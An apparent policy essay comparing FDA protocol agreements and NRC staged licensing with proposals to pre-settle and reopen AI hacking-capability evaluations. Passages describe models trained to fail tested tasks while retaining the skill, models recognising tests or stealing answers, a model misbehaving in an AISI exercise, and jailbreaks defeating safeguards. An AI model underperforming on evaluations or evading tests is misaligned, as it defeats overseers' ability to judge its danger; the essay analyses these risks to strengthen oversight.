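Most disputes over an evaluation start after the developer has a score, when each side knows which method would favor it. A developer whose model solved 38 of 100 hacking tasks has a reason to defend allowing one attempt per task, while a critic who wants to stop the release has a reason to demand ten. Under staged review, an agency could hear that argument before the test and then treat the question as settled. US regulators already do this for some drug trials and nuclear reactors.

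### A written agreement on a drug trial

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The main trials can take years, and if the FDA rejects their design afterward, the company may have to start again. A 1997 law therefore lets companies ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews the plan for a trial before it begins and, if satisfied, agrees to the plan in writing.

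According to the FDA's guidance *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), an agreement covers the critical parts of a trial's design, such as who may take part, the dose, the outcome the trial will measure and the planned statistics. The company submits the full plan with specific questions, and the FDA aims to reply within 45 days. It won't assess a clinical trial that has already started. If the two sides can't agree, the company may run the trial anyway and defend the design when it applies for approval.

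An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still has to judge the results and the rest of the application. The agreement also stops binding the FDA if the company departs from the plan, for example by measuring a different outcome.

Once testing begins, the U.S. Code (2020) allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company can consent in writing, or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can find that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has been identified since testing began. The director must put the decision in writing and offer the company a meeting, and the company can appeal within the FDA.

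The FDA's examples of such issues include new data casting doubt on whether the agreed outcome matters to patients, new safety concerns, and false or missing information in the company's request. The guidance also allows for "a reevaluation or improved understanding" of existing knowledge, which comes close to letting the agency change its mind about the same evidence. While the guidance was in draft, BIO (2016), a trade association for biotechnology companies, asked for a clearer definition because companies need one to judge how much an agreement is worth.

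### Fish oil and heart attacks

The FDA used this exception against Amarin, the maker of Vascepa, a drug purified from fish oil. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015) gives the agency's account. Rosebraugh, whose FDA office oversaw the drug's review, made this sworn statement in Amarin's lawsuit against the FDA.

In 2012 the FDA approved Amarin's drug Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people who already took statins and whose triglycerides were high but not extreme. Doctors would prescribe it to these patients mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Under a special protocol assessment, Amarin ran a trial called ANCHOR that measured triglycerides instead, on the theory that lowering them would lower the risk.

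ANCHOR met its own goals, and Amarin applied for the wider approval in February 2013. But between 2010 and 2013, researchers reported three large trials of other drugs. In each, the drug lowered triglycerides in patients taking statins but showed no added protection against heart attacks and strokes. Researchers presented the largest trial, with 25,673 patients, a month after Amarin applied.

In October the FDA's outside advisers voted 9–2 that the FDA should not approve the wider use until Amarin finished another trial, REDUCE-IT, which counted heart attacks and strokes directly. The FDA then withdrew the agreement. Amarin asked the agency to reconsider, then appealed internally at two levels, and lost each time.

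Amarin had met the agreed target in ANCHOR, and Rosebraugh did not suggest that the company had run the trial badly. But the FDA no longer believed that meeting the target showed what it was supposed to show. Someone who accepts the score of 38 but denies that it means the model is safe is raising the same kind of dispute. The FDA was at least consistent, since it also removed similar uses from the labels of two drugs already on sale.

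In 2018 Amarin reported that patients on Vascepa in the REDUCE-IT trial had about 25% fewer major cardiovascular events than those on placebo, and the FDA approved the drug for wider use the following year. Some cardiologists suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo made the benefit look larger than it was. The withdrawal may still have delayed a useful drug, but ANCHOR could not have shown that the drug was useful.

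Such withdrawals are rare. Rosebraugh counted ten among about 1,000 agreements, and the FDA puts the share at under 1%. The agency attributes this to its careful review of plans. Reluctance to admit mistakes would also produce a low figure, and the figure excludes drugs that failed to win approval but whose agreements stayed in force.

### An objection that came back

Lykos Therapeutics wanted to use the drug MDMA alongside therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. At a 2016 meeting, the FDA warned the company that participants would be able to tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo, which could bias the results. According to AgencyIQ's *The FDA rejected a psychedelic sponsor’s bid for approval*, the FDA suggested comparing MDMA with another active drug, but Lykos did not do so. In 2017 the company took its trial design through a special protocol assessment.

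The problem came up again in June 2024, when the FDA's outside advisers voted 10–1 against recommending the treatment, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Lykos’ MDMA-Assisted PTSD Therapy After Negative Adcomm* (2024). Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts* reports that one of their main concerns was that most participants had correctly guessed what they were taking. The FDA refused approval in August.

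MAPS, the nonprofit that founded Lykos, accuses the FDA of having "moved the goalposts" by accepting the design in 2017 and changing its standard for blinding after the trials (*Statement on FDA’s Public Release of Complete Response Letter for MDMA-assisted Therapy*, 2025). MAPS has an interest in the outcome, and the refusal letter gives its accusation only limited support. Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos* identifies three grounds that ruled out approval: Lykos had not recorded "positive" side effects, it had too little evidence that the benefit lasted, and its selection of participants was biased. Blinding was not among them. HCPLive (2025) explains that these side effects bear on the drug's potential for abuse, and that the bias came from including participants who had used MDMA before.

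So a company can keep its agreement and still lose on another issue. The blinding dispute also shows the drawback of settling a method in private. The FDA and the company both knew about the weakness before the trial, when adding an active comparison drug would have been cheapest. The FDA can ask outside advisers about a trial plan, but it generally closes those discussions to the public. In this case, outside experts pressed the objection in public seven years later, when the only remedy was another trial.

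### From site to startup

The NRC also settles questions in stages, but it lets the public object at each one. Under its older procedure, a company got a permit to build a reactor and later a separate license to run it, so objectors could contest the design after the company had spent billions on the plant. Part 52 of the NRC's regulations moves most of those arguments to before construction begins.

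| Step | What the NRC decides | What people can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | Whether a location suits a reactor within stated limits | The analysis of the site, at a hearing |
| Design certification | Whether a standard reactor design is safe | The design, by commenting on a proposed rule |
| Combined license | Whether a company may build a particular plant, and which tests it must pass before it runs | Whatever the earlier steps left open |
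| Final check | Whether the finished plant passes those tests | Whether it fails one, and whether that would be unsafe |

A company can skip the site permit or the certified design, but it must then defend the site or the design in the combined license case. Using them shortens that case. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an application based on a certified design can go on the focused track under the new hearing rules instead of the slower standard track.

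The NRC treats the questions it settled in a site permit as closed in later cases, with five exceptions listed in eCFR's *Finality of early site permit determinations*. An objector can argue that the planned reactor doesn't fit the permit's limits, that the company hasn't met the permit's terms, or that the NRC shouldn't grant a variance the company wants. The objector can also raise new information about emergency planning, or a significant environmental issue that the permit case left unresolved or that significant new information has changed. Any other objection has to go into a petition to change the permit.

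The NRC also limits itself. While the permit is in force, the agency generally can't add conditions unless they are necessary for adequate protection or to enforce the rules that applied when it issued the permit.

The NRC certifies a design by adopting a regulation, so the ban on challenging regulations in licensing cases also protects the design. Someone who thinks a certified cooling system is unsafe can't argue that before a licensing board, though she can argue that a company's plant departs from the certified design.

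The combined license must list the inspections, tests and analyses that the company will carry out on the finished plant, and the results that count as passing. This list is the closest equivalent to a test plan for an AI model. The regulation calls these acceptance criteria "necessary and sufficient" to show that the company has built the plant properly and will run it as licensed (eCFR). People can contest criteria written for a particular plant while the license case is open, years before anyone runs the tests.

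If the plant later fails a criterion, the company can repair the plant or ask the NRC to amend the license. An amendment gives the public a new chance to request a hearing, so the company can't quietly lower the passing mark. But if the NRC finds that an amendment raises no significant hazard, it can put the change into effect before holding the hearing.

For the final check, eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* requires the NRC to publish a notice at least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel. People then have 60 days to request a hearing and make their prima facie case. They can't argue at the hearing that a criterion was too lenient, though they can petition the NRC to change it. Fuel loading goes ahead in the meantime unless the NRC makes an immediately effective order.

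The company may not have finished its tests when the notice appears. If any remain 225 days before fuel loading, the company must describe the procedures and methods it will use for them. The public therefore learns how the company will run a test before it has a result. AI developers rarely disclose their test methods this early.

Objectors challenged this arrangement in court because the Atomic Energy Act provides for a hearing before the NRC grants a license. The D.C. Circuit accepted the arrangement in 1992. According to ELR's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC*, the court concluded that the Act didn't require the NRC to rehear questions it had already resolved, and that a petition was an adequate way to raise new information.

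The gap between the hearing and the final check can be long. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC issued the site permit in August 2009 and the combined license in February 2012. It found that the first of the two new reactors had met its acceptance criteria in August 2022.

### Who would decide the number of attempts?

No AI regulator has adopted either system, but researchers have proposed ways to have arguments about method earlier or assign them to someone other than the developer. The proposals would handle the dispute over one attempt per task quite differently.

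In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Development would have to stop if the experts found the justifications inadequate or if the tests showed that the model was too dangerous.

For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions: that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real task, and that the testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability. In the hacking example, the developer would have to state in writing, and defend, the assumption that one attempt per task is enough to show what an attacker could achieve. The objector would no longer have to discover the number of attempts or prove that more would change the score.

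For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They think a developer may be able to justify its elicitation where the danger is human misuse, since it can give its testers better access than the public will have. They don't see how anyone could currently justify it where the danger is a model acting on its own. Their proposal would therefore allow a good hacking test to count in a developer's favor, but it might stop development over risks from autonomous models. It also doesn't make an accepted assumption final, so a developer might have to defend it again for its next model.

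Safety cases could divide the review in a more orderly way. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their basic process, a reviewer receives the finished case, but a regulator could instead review the first three parts before the test and the evidence afterward. The objectives would set the acceptable level of risk. In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The regulator would consider the dispute over the single attempt when reviewing the arguments, which have to explain why the evidence will be good enough.

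Reviewers can't always judge the argument for a method before they see the results. They might accept one attempt per task because the developer says its models rarely succeed on a second try, and then find transcripts in which the model came within one step of solving 20 more tasks. A sensible approval would therefore be conditional. For instance, the regulator could accept one attempt per task provided that a second attempt at a sample of failed tasks added almost nothing to the score. If it added more, the approval would lapse, much as a site permit doesn't cover a reactor that exceeds the permit's limits.

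Reviewing a safety case in parts would not fix the weaknesses of safety cases themselves. Buhl and colleagues report criticism that safety cases create false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would give the dispute to independent auditors with access to confidential information. The auditors could choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking only the developer's. An auditor who thought ten attempts were right would run ten. The developer could correct factual errors in her report but should not have undue influence over its conclusions.

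The proposal grades audits at four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

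A higher level would help most with a dispute about what the developer did. An auditor with full records could discover that the developer ran the test with ten attempts and published the score from one. It would help less with a dispute about what the developer should have done, because two honest auditors with the same records might still choose different numbers of attempts. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors. That body could also set a common method, but this would again raise the question of who may object to that method.

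Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. For example, a finding based on a certain set of hacking tools would lapse when much better tools appeared. This would give the developer less certainty than an FDA agreement, which lasts until an official decides to withdraw it.

### The hacking test in March and June

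Suppose a law combined the useful parts of these systems. In March, while its model is still in training, a developer files a test plan with an agency. The plan proposes 100 hacking tasks, one attempt at each, a standard set of tools and a threshold of 50. It describes the kinds of tasks and their difficulty, but an outside laboratory keeps the tasks themselves secret.

The public has 60 days to object. The objector says that hackers can try again, and cites AISI's results on larger budgets. The developer says that many targets lock an attacker out. The agency settles on ten attempts. The developer then asks for a higher threshold, since it had chosen 50 with single attempts in mind. This request would look suspicious after a score of 59, but before the test it is an ordinary technical argument. The agency keeps 50, reasoning that a model able to solve half the tasks is dangerous however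 many attempts it needs. It publishes its reasons and closes the matter.

In June the laboratory runs the test and the model scores 59. The developer can't argue that ten attempts were too many or that the threshold should have been 60. It can still argue that the laboratory carried out the plan badly, for example because the grader accepted wrong answers or the model had unauthorized internet access. If the model had scored 38, the objector could have made the same kind of argument.

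The parties can also argue about interpretation, but the agency would have to define that narrowly. In June, they could reasonably argue about whether to count a run in which the model stole the answer, or whether signs that the model recognized the test make a low score unreliable. Allowing the developer to argue that a score of 59 isn't dangerous would reopen the dispute over the threshold.

The objector's complaints would therefore divide between the two stages. She would have to say during the 60 days that the developer was testing the wrong risk, that one attempt was too few, or that a model below the threshold could still be dangerous. She could complain in June that the grader had rejected 14 correct solutions, and that the outside test was missing if the plan had promised one.

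The developer would benefit too. Under the EU's procedure, it may not see the Commission's method until the preliminary findings. In this example, it knows the method before the test and can plan safeguards for a possible failure. The number of special protocol assessments suggests that companies value this certainty even without a promise of approval.

### What can go wrong with a fixed plan?

The arrangement depends on nobody knowing the result in March, which is much harder to ensure for AI than for drugs. A drug company can't find out how a large trial will end without running it. An AI developer can test an early version of its model privately, for perhaps $1,000 at AISI's average cost per run, and then propose a plan the model would pass. An agency could reduce this advantage by requiring the developer to disclose every earlier result on similar tasks, penalizing omissions, and using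 new tasks for the official test.

A low score is a pass on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a developer could also train its model to fail or refuse the kinds of tasks in the plan while leaving closely related skills intact. An attacker could still use a model that passed this way. A drug company can't adjust a molecule like this once a trial is under way. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but the plan has to include some information about them or nobody can object to it. The agency could let the laboratory choose from a much wider range of tasks than the developer could train against.

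More basically, the agency would be settling how to test a model that doesn't exist yet. The NRC can write acceptance criteria for a reactor years ahead because engineers have drawings of it. AI developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may find ways to cause harm that its evaluators never considered, or do something dangerous without the skills the test tasks measure. For example, tests planned in advance to check whether a model can hack on its own would not reveal that it had become unusually good at deceiving people.

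The agency could treat the plan as a minimum, so that the laboratory would have to run the agreed test but could add others and report anything alarming. The agency could also let people raise an ability that the plan didn't cover, copying the site permit's exception for significant environmental issues that nobody resolved earlier. The developer would lose some certainty, but nobody could reopen the argument about the number of attempts without new evidence on that point.

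Early closure is also fair to outsiders only if they can take part early. They can't in a special protocol assessment, because the public normally learns nothing about the discussions. Part 52 does better, with public notice and a hearing on the site, but people have to notice a case years before construction and find the money to hire experts. The law requires some hearings even when nobody objects, and the NRC has recently moved these from the end of its review to the early stages, when it expects public input to be most informative.

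An AI agency would have weeks to hear objections, while the NRC has years. To make 60 days long enough, the agency would have to publish everything in the test plan except the tasks, and probably pay for some expert help. The EU's scientific panel could provide that help there, since its members already advise the AI Office. If only the developer and the agency take part in March, the objector will first hear about the single attempt in June, after the agency has closed the question.

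## When may a settled evaluation be reopened?

Suppose an agency accepts the score of 38 out of 100, closes the question, and lets the developer release the model. The following spring, a programmer publishes a free tool that helps AI models plan an attack and check each step. With the tool, the unchanged model solves 59 of the same 100 hacking tasks, still with one attempt at each.

Finality needs exceptions. If an evaluation could never be reopened, the model would stay on the market without the extra safeguards that a score above 50 requires. But the exceptions can't cover every new tool, because programmers publish such tools constantly and no evaluation would stay settled. The easiest exception to justify is for deception, since a developer that hid a bad result shouldn't benefit from finality. The harder case is when nobody lied and the model hasn't changed, but the test now looks too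 weak. The FDA's exception for a "substantial scientific issue" can cover that situation, as it did for Amarin's fish oil.

### The Commission's open list

Article 6(2) of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 gives several grounds on which the Commission may reopen, by a new decision, proceedings it closed without a fine.

The Commission can reopen a case if the measures it requested turn out not to work, or if the developer breaks a commitment that the Commission made binding. For example, if the developer settled a dispute by adding filters against hacking and someone then found a jailbreak that defeats them, the Commission could reopen the case without proving anything about the original test.

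It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The article doesn't mention intent, so an honest mistake should be enough. This ground would cover a developer that ran the test with ten attempts and submitted only the score from one. It would probably also cover a developer that mistakenly said its test environment had no internet connection.

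The last ground is a significant change in the systemic risks that the model poses in the EU. This ground is the most relevant to the new tool, because criminals can also download the tool and use it to do more harm with the same model.

A better test method alone doesn't clearly fit any of these grounds. Suppose researchers found a more accurate way to estimate hacking ability from the original transcripts, and it showed that the model had been over the threshold all along. Attackers could do no more than before, so the risk wouldn't have changed, only the Commission's knowledge of it. And if the developer had accurately described a poor test, its information wouldn't be incomplete either.

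The Commission could probably reopen the case anyway, because the word "including" before the grounds suggests that they are examples rather than a full list. A developer that objected would have to rely on general principles of EU law, such as legal certainty. This flexibility is useful in a field where methods change quickly, but it means a developer can't tell from the text how much protection a closed case gives it. The article also doesn't specify how strong the new evidence must be.

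Only the Commission can use Article 6(2). A researcher who gets a score of 59 can send it to the AI Office but has no right to a decision on whether to reopen the case. The article covers only cases that ended without a fine, so a developer that paid a fine because of a test that later proved faulty would need another legal route.

If the AI Office tested a model and never opened proceedings, there is nothing to reopen. The Office can test the model again if the conditions in Article 92 are met.

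### Reopening a nuclear case

In nuclear licensing, outsiders can ask to reopen a closed record, but they need much more evidence than for an ordinary contention. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Motions to reopen* (2004), as it applied in July 2026, they must act in time, raise a significant safety or environmental issue, and show that their evidence would probably have led to a materially different result if the board had considered it from the start. A board may excuse lateness if the issue is "exceptionally grave".

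The person asking to reopen the matter must attach affidavits from experts or from people who know the facts, and explain separately how she meets each requirement. If nobody has raised the issue before, she must also pass the ordinary test for late contentions. Boards usually allow 30 days to file after new information becomes available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), which proposed in March to add that period to its rules.

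An objector can raise an ordinary contention without rerunning the test, but to reopen a closed record she would need evidence that the model would probably have scored at least 50. Proof that the new tool raises the score from 38 to 45 would not be enough. She might have to run the test herself to get the evidence she needs.

The test is also awkward for whistleblowers. Under the NRC's rule, anyone who relies on a confidential informant must tell the board who the informant is and ask for an order protecting the informant's identity. By contrast, an engineer who reports a hidden result through the European Commission's whistleblower tool can stay anonymous.

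### When does the record close?

The reopening test applies only after the record closes, so the closing date matters. The NRC's practice has been to close the record at the end of the evidentiary hearing, or earlier if no contentions are left. The agency worried that people could keep a record open until the end of its review by filing one contention after another, even if none was admissible.

In March, the NRC therefore proposed a "Standard Record Closure Date" for each case, generally the date by which the board should have ruled on the first round of contentions. Anyone who filed a new contention after that would have to meet the reopening test, so that only "critical issues" could enter the case late. If a contention was still pending on the closing date, the record would stay open for that issue alone.

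The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that a fixed date might encourage people to file new contentions just before it. The risk is real because a contention filed the day before must meet a much easier test than one filed the day after. But an early filing also gives the company and the board more time to deal with the problem, so the incentive isn't entirely bad.

The National Law Review reports that the final rule kept this cutoff but renamed it the "Standard Hearing Completion Date". According to The Vanguard USA, the NRC must state the date in the notice announcing the hearing, so everyone knows from the start when the stricter test takes effect.

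A 1984 court decision, *Deukmejian v. NRC*, limits how far the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can restrict challenges. A participant in a proceeding on a plant's full-power operating license wanted to contest an extension of the plant's separate low-power license, and the NRC required the participant to meet the reopening test. The D.C. Circuit held that the extension was a separate proceeding, so the NRC had denied the participant a hearing that the law guaranteed. In its March proposal, the NRC concluded from the case that it must give people at least one opportunity to take part before it closes the record.

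An AI agency should follow the same principle. If a developer wants approval for a new version of its model, objectors should be able to contest that version under the ordinary rules, even if the agency has settled its evaluation of the old one. Otherwise a developer could get one modest model approved and use that decision to shield all its successors from challenge.

Asking the NRC to reopen a case doesn't by itself suspend a license. Under the agency's case law, a person seeking to suspend a licensing decision must show irreparable harm that is "imminent, certain, and great", or that she is virtually certain to win. The objector in the example could hardly prove that a particular criminal is about to use the model against a particular hospital. Under these rules, the model would probably stay on sale while the board considered the score of 59.

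### How long does a score last?

Whether a strict reopening test is reasonable depends on how quickly evaluations go out of date. For AI models this can happen within months, even if the developer changes nothing.

Better software alone greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that such gains were common. They reviewed techniques for improving finished models, including better prompts, access to tools, and ways of choosing the best of several answers. They estimated that to get the same improvement from training, a developer would have needed more than 5 times as much computing power for most techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some.

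The review covers benchmarks from 2023 and earlier, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. Developers now also build many of these techniques into their models before testing, which should leave less room for improvement afterward. But AISI's results from this year show that recent models still gain a lot from larger token budgets.

Those results allow a rough calculation of how long the score of 38 might last. In AISI's illustration, a model gains a little over five percentage points each time its token budget doubles. If attackers have a fixed amount of money and the price of tokens halves every six months, the number of tokens they can afford will double at the same rate, and the model will reach 50 in about 13 months. If prices halve every three months, it will take less than seven months.

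This assumes that the gains continue at the same rate and that money is what limits attackers. It still shows why one expiry date wouldn't suit every model. If prices halve every six months, a model that scores 45 will reach the threshold in less than six months, while one that scores 20 will take almost three years.

New jailbreaks can make an evaluation of a model's safeguards outdated even faster. Although Fable 5's safeguards had been tested at length before launch, a researcher found a way around some of them within about two weeks of it. A jailbreak matters much less to an inability argument. If the developer switched off the safeguards for the test and the model still solved only 38 tasks, a jailbreak doesn't make it any better at hacking.

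Serious incidents can also undermine an evaluation, though it may take a long time to find out how. Mythos 5 was already in use when it misbehaved in AISI's exercise in July, but AISI and Anthropic didn't publish their detailed studies until October. An agency that waited for them would have left the old evaluation in place for three months.

### Newer models and older scores

New models are a separate reason to test again, because they bring the fastest progress in AI. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

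These figures strongly support evaluating each new model. They are only a weak reason to reopen the evaluation of an old one, because they don't show that the agent from 2025 has improved. Such a large rise in scores over 13 months also weakens the argument that a new model is similar to one already tested.

Newer models can still affect the risk from an older one. An attacker might use a new model to write better tools for an old model that has weaker safeguards. But if a much better hacking model is freely available, few attackers will use the old one, and defenders may have used newer models to fix the flaws it can exploit. An agency that reopened the case would have to consider these effects as well as the score.

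### When do developers test again?

Most developers have promised to repeat their evaluations in some circumstances. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published frameworks covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. The exceptions were Cohere's, xAI's and NVIDIA's. Developers typically committed to testing during training, before release and after release.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the frameworks METR examined, required a full assessment of a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this standard after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic measured the latter improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them directly.

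A six-month limit seems sensible because Davidson and colleagues found that a single good technique could improve a model more than a fourfold increase in compute would. Even six months might be slightly too long, though, for a model that scores 45 on the hacking test.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies more on judgment. It covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the changes mean that the earlier capabilities report no longer reasonably applies. This would include a powerful tool that OpenAI added to its own product, but not necessarily one that someone outside the company published.

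Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The code's examples include new tools, larger computing budgets, serious incidents, near misses involving similar models, and material improvements in evaluation methods. For their most capable models, signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, including for models whose abilities and tools haven't changed.

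Under the code, then, a developer may have to reconsider its conclusion when a better test method appears, although Article 6(2) doesn't list such a method as a ground for reopening a case. If a signatory ignored the method, the Commission might not need to reopen the case, because it could investigate the failure to update the report as a new matter.

California's SB 53 requires much less. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but no provision of the law makes the earlier evaluation invalid after an incident.

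### Four triggers and their loopholes

These rules rely on four kinds of trigger, which place the burden of proof on different people.

| Trigger | Who must prove what | How someone could abuse it | Would the new tool reopen the score of 38? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The developer must show again that the model is below the threshold | The developer repeats the old test with old tools, or objectors save their complaints for the renewal | Yes, but only on the expiry date, and only if the new test uses current tools |
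| Material change to the model | The agency or an objector must show that the model has changed enough to matter | The developer divides a large update into small ones | No, unless the developer adds the tool to its product or the rule counts outside tools |
| New evidence | The objector must show that the evidence is new and would probably change the result | The developer denies testers access, or objectors file a series of weak findings | Yes, if she can show a score near 59 |
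| Incident | The agency must show that the model was involved in something serious | The developer fails to report an incident or blames the user, or a rival exaggerates a minor one | No, until someone uses the tool and causes or nearly causes harm |

A fixed expiry date is the only trigger that works when nobody outside the company is monitoring the model. It also costs the most, because the developer has to retest even models that are obviously still safe. An agency could reduce unnecessary retesting by letting evaluations last longer for models with low dangerous-capability scores.

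A rule that reopens an evaluation when the model changes is easy to apply if the developer retrains the model, but the developer knows far more than anyone else about what changed. To stop developers from avoiding the rule by splitting a large change into small updates, an agency could compare each version with the last one it evaluated rather than with the previous version.

An incident is the hardest trigger for reopening an evaluation to dispute, but it usually comes too late. Counting near misses, as the code of practice does, reduces the delay. But it may discourage developers from looking for near misses, because each one they find could reopen an evaluation.

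### From 38 to 59

New evidence is the best trigger for the new tool, because the tool appeared after the agency closed the question, attackers can use it, and it takes the model past the threshold. Under the NRC's test, an objector with expert affidavits and a documented score of 59 would have a strong case if she filed within about 30 days. In the EU, the Commission could treat the tool as a significant change in risk.

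She may be unable to get that score, however. The public version of the model might refuse the tasks, the outside laboratory keeps the tasks secret, and the developer could suspend her account for trying to hack with the model. Requiring her to prove a score of at least 50 would then protect the developer simply because the developer controls access to the model.

An agency could instead divide the burden between the objector and the developer. The objector would have to show that the tool is available to attackers and that it has raised the scores of comparable models by at least 12 points, the difference between 38 and 50. The developer would then have to rerun the test with the tool, which would cost roughly $1,000 plus staff time. The 12-point requirement would exclude most new tools, so the developer wouldn't have to retest its model every week.

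The agency should also reopen only the question that the new evidence affects, as the NRC does when it keeps a record open for a single pending issue. The objector could argue about the tool but couldn't also demand ten attempts per task. The developer could argue that the tool wouldn't work against real targets, but it couldn't ask for a threshold of 60 unless it had written down at the time that the threshold of 50 was based on the tools then available.

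If the score of 59 stands, the developer may not have to withdraw the model. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards above 50, and the developer can add them to a model that runs on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model without the safeguards. Reopening the evaluation would then do little to reduce the danger, so an agency should demand a much larger safety margin before it lets a developer publish the weights.

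## What do limits on objections save, and what do they miss?

People who want tighter limits on objections say that hearings are slow and expensive and rarely change a decision. Their opponents say that limits shut out objections that would have revealed a serious mistake. US nuclear licensing provides decades of evidence on the first claim. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that contested cases cost several million dollars each, but they seem to have caused only a small part of the delay in licensing new reactors. The evidence on the second claim is mostly individual cases, because a regulator can't count the mistakes it never noticed.

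### How long did hearings take, and who won?

The NRC said in October that contested hearings had often taken years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Finan (2025) says only that hearings sometimes take a year or more, in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, a report written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing of new reactors.

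The parties spent much of that time waiting. In its March proposal, the NRC said that boards took about 3.5 months on average to rule on a contention. The parties then waited for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review, periodically updating their document disclosures, before the hearing phase began. That phase was supposed to last about nine months but usually took substantially longer.

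Over the past 20 years, boards granted a hearing in 60% of the cases where someone requested one. But one admissible contention is enough to get a hearing, and the NRC says that boards reject most contentions. Many of the cases where boards grant a hearing never reach a full one. Four of the eight combined licenses that the NRC granted for large reactors had a full hearing, and the rate was lower for early site permits and license renewals.

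None of these figures shows how often the objectors were right. The NRC granted all eight licenses, so they exclude any application that failed because of an objection. The NRC also expects to grant a hearing in about nine cases a year but to hold only five, because the parties will resolve the other disputes first. Some of those objectors will have given up, but in other cases the company may have corrected its analysis. If the developer in the hacking example reran its test with ten attempts as soon as a board admitted the objection, the statistics would show a case with no hearing, even though the objection had led to the new test.

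### What held up the reactors?

According to Finan, hearings played a minor part in licensing delays for the last round of large reactors. The license for the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about 3.5 years instead of the expected 2 to 2.5, and the one for V.C. Summer in South Carolina took about four. Both took longer mainly because the NRC had not finished certifying the reactor design, which needed changes to meet new requirements. A few other licenses took six to nine years, largely because the companies slowed down for business reasons.

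Recent improvements also came mainly from changes other than limits on contentions. In May 2024 the NRC expected to spend 27 months reviewing TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. About a year later it had cut the schedule to 19 months, mainly by streamlining its management, environmental and expert reviews and running them in parallel. Because Finan wants stricter limits on contentions, this evidence that the worst delays had other causes is more convincing than it would be from an opponent of those limits.

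Reformers do have a good answer, which is that hearings matter more when technical reviews are short. Few people notice a hearing after a four-year review, but a hearing of nine months or more after a 17-month review lengthens the process by at least half. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), expected the new rules to make hearings less likely to determine when a project gets its license, which would help companies plan and raise money.

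The new rules should largely solve this problem, because hearings will run alongside the staff's review. Rejecting a contention will still save legal fees, but it will no longer speed up the license. Hearing objections during an agency's review therefore weakens the strongest practical argument for keeping them out.

Finan also cites a finding by Idaho National Laboratory that the mandatory hearing, which the law requires even if nobody objects, typically delayed a license by about six months and offered little benefit. Bowen, Ponangi and Burns (2023), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, also concluded that the commissioners' review at this hearing added negligible value. Only the company and the NRC's staff take part in it, and by then both usually support the application. These findings are therefore poor evidence about hearings where someone is trying to prove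 the analysis wrong.

### Where the $51.7 million comes from

In March the NRC estimated that its proposed rules would save a net $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030. It assumed that 15 cases a year would involve a hearing request, and multiplied the hours each side would spend by an hourly rate.

| Who | Hours per case, old rules | Hours per case, proposed rules | Cost per hour | Saving over five years |
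|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company applying | 3,925 | 3,300 | $459 | $21.5 million |
| Licensing boards and other NRC decision-making staff | 4,700 | 3,450 | $158 | $14.8 million |
| NRC technical staff and lawyers | 4,150 | 3,050 | $158 | $13.0 million |
| Objector | 1,950 | 1,650 | $296, rising to $328 | $2.7 million |

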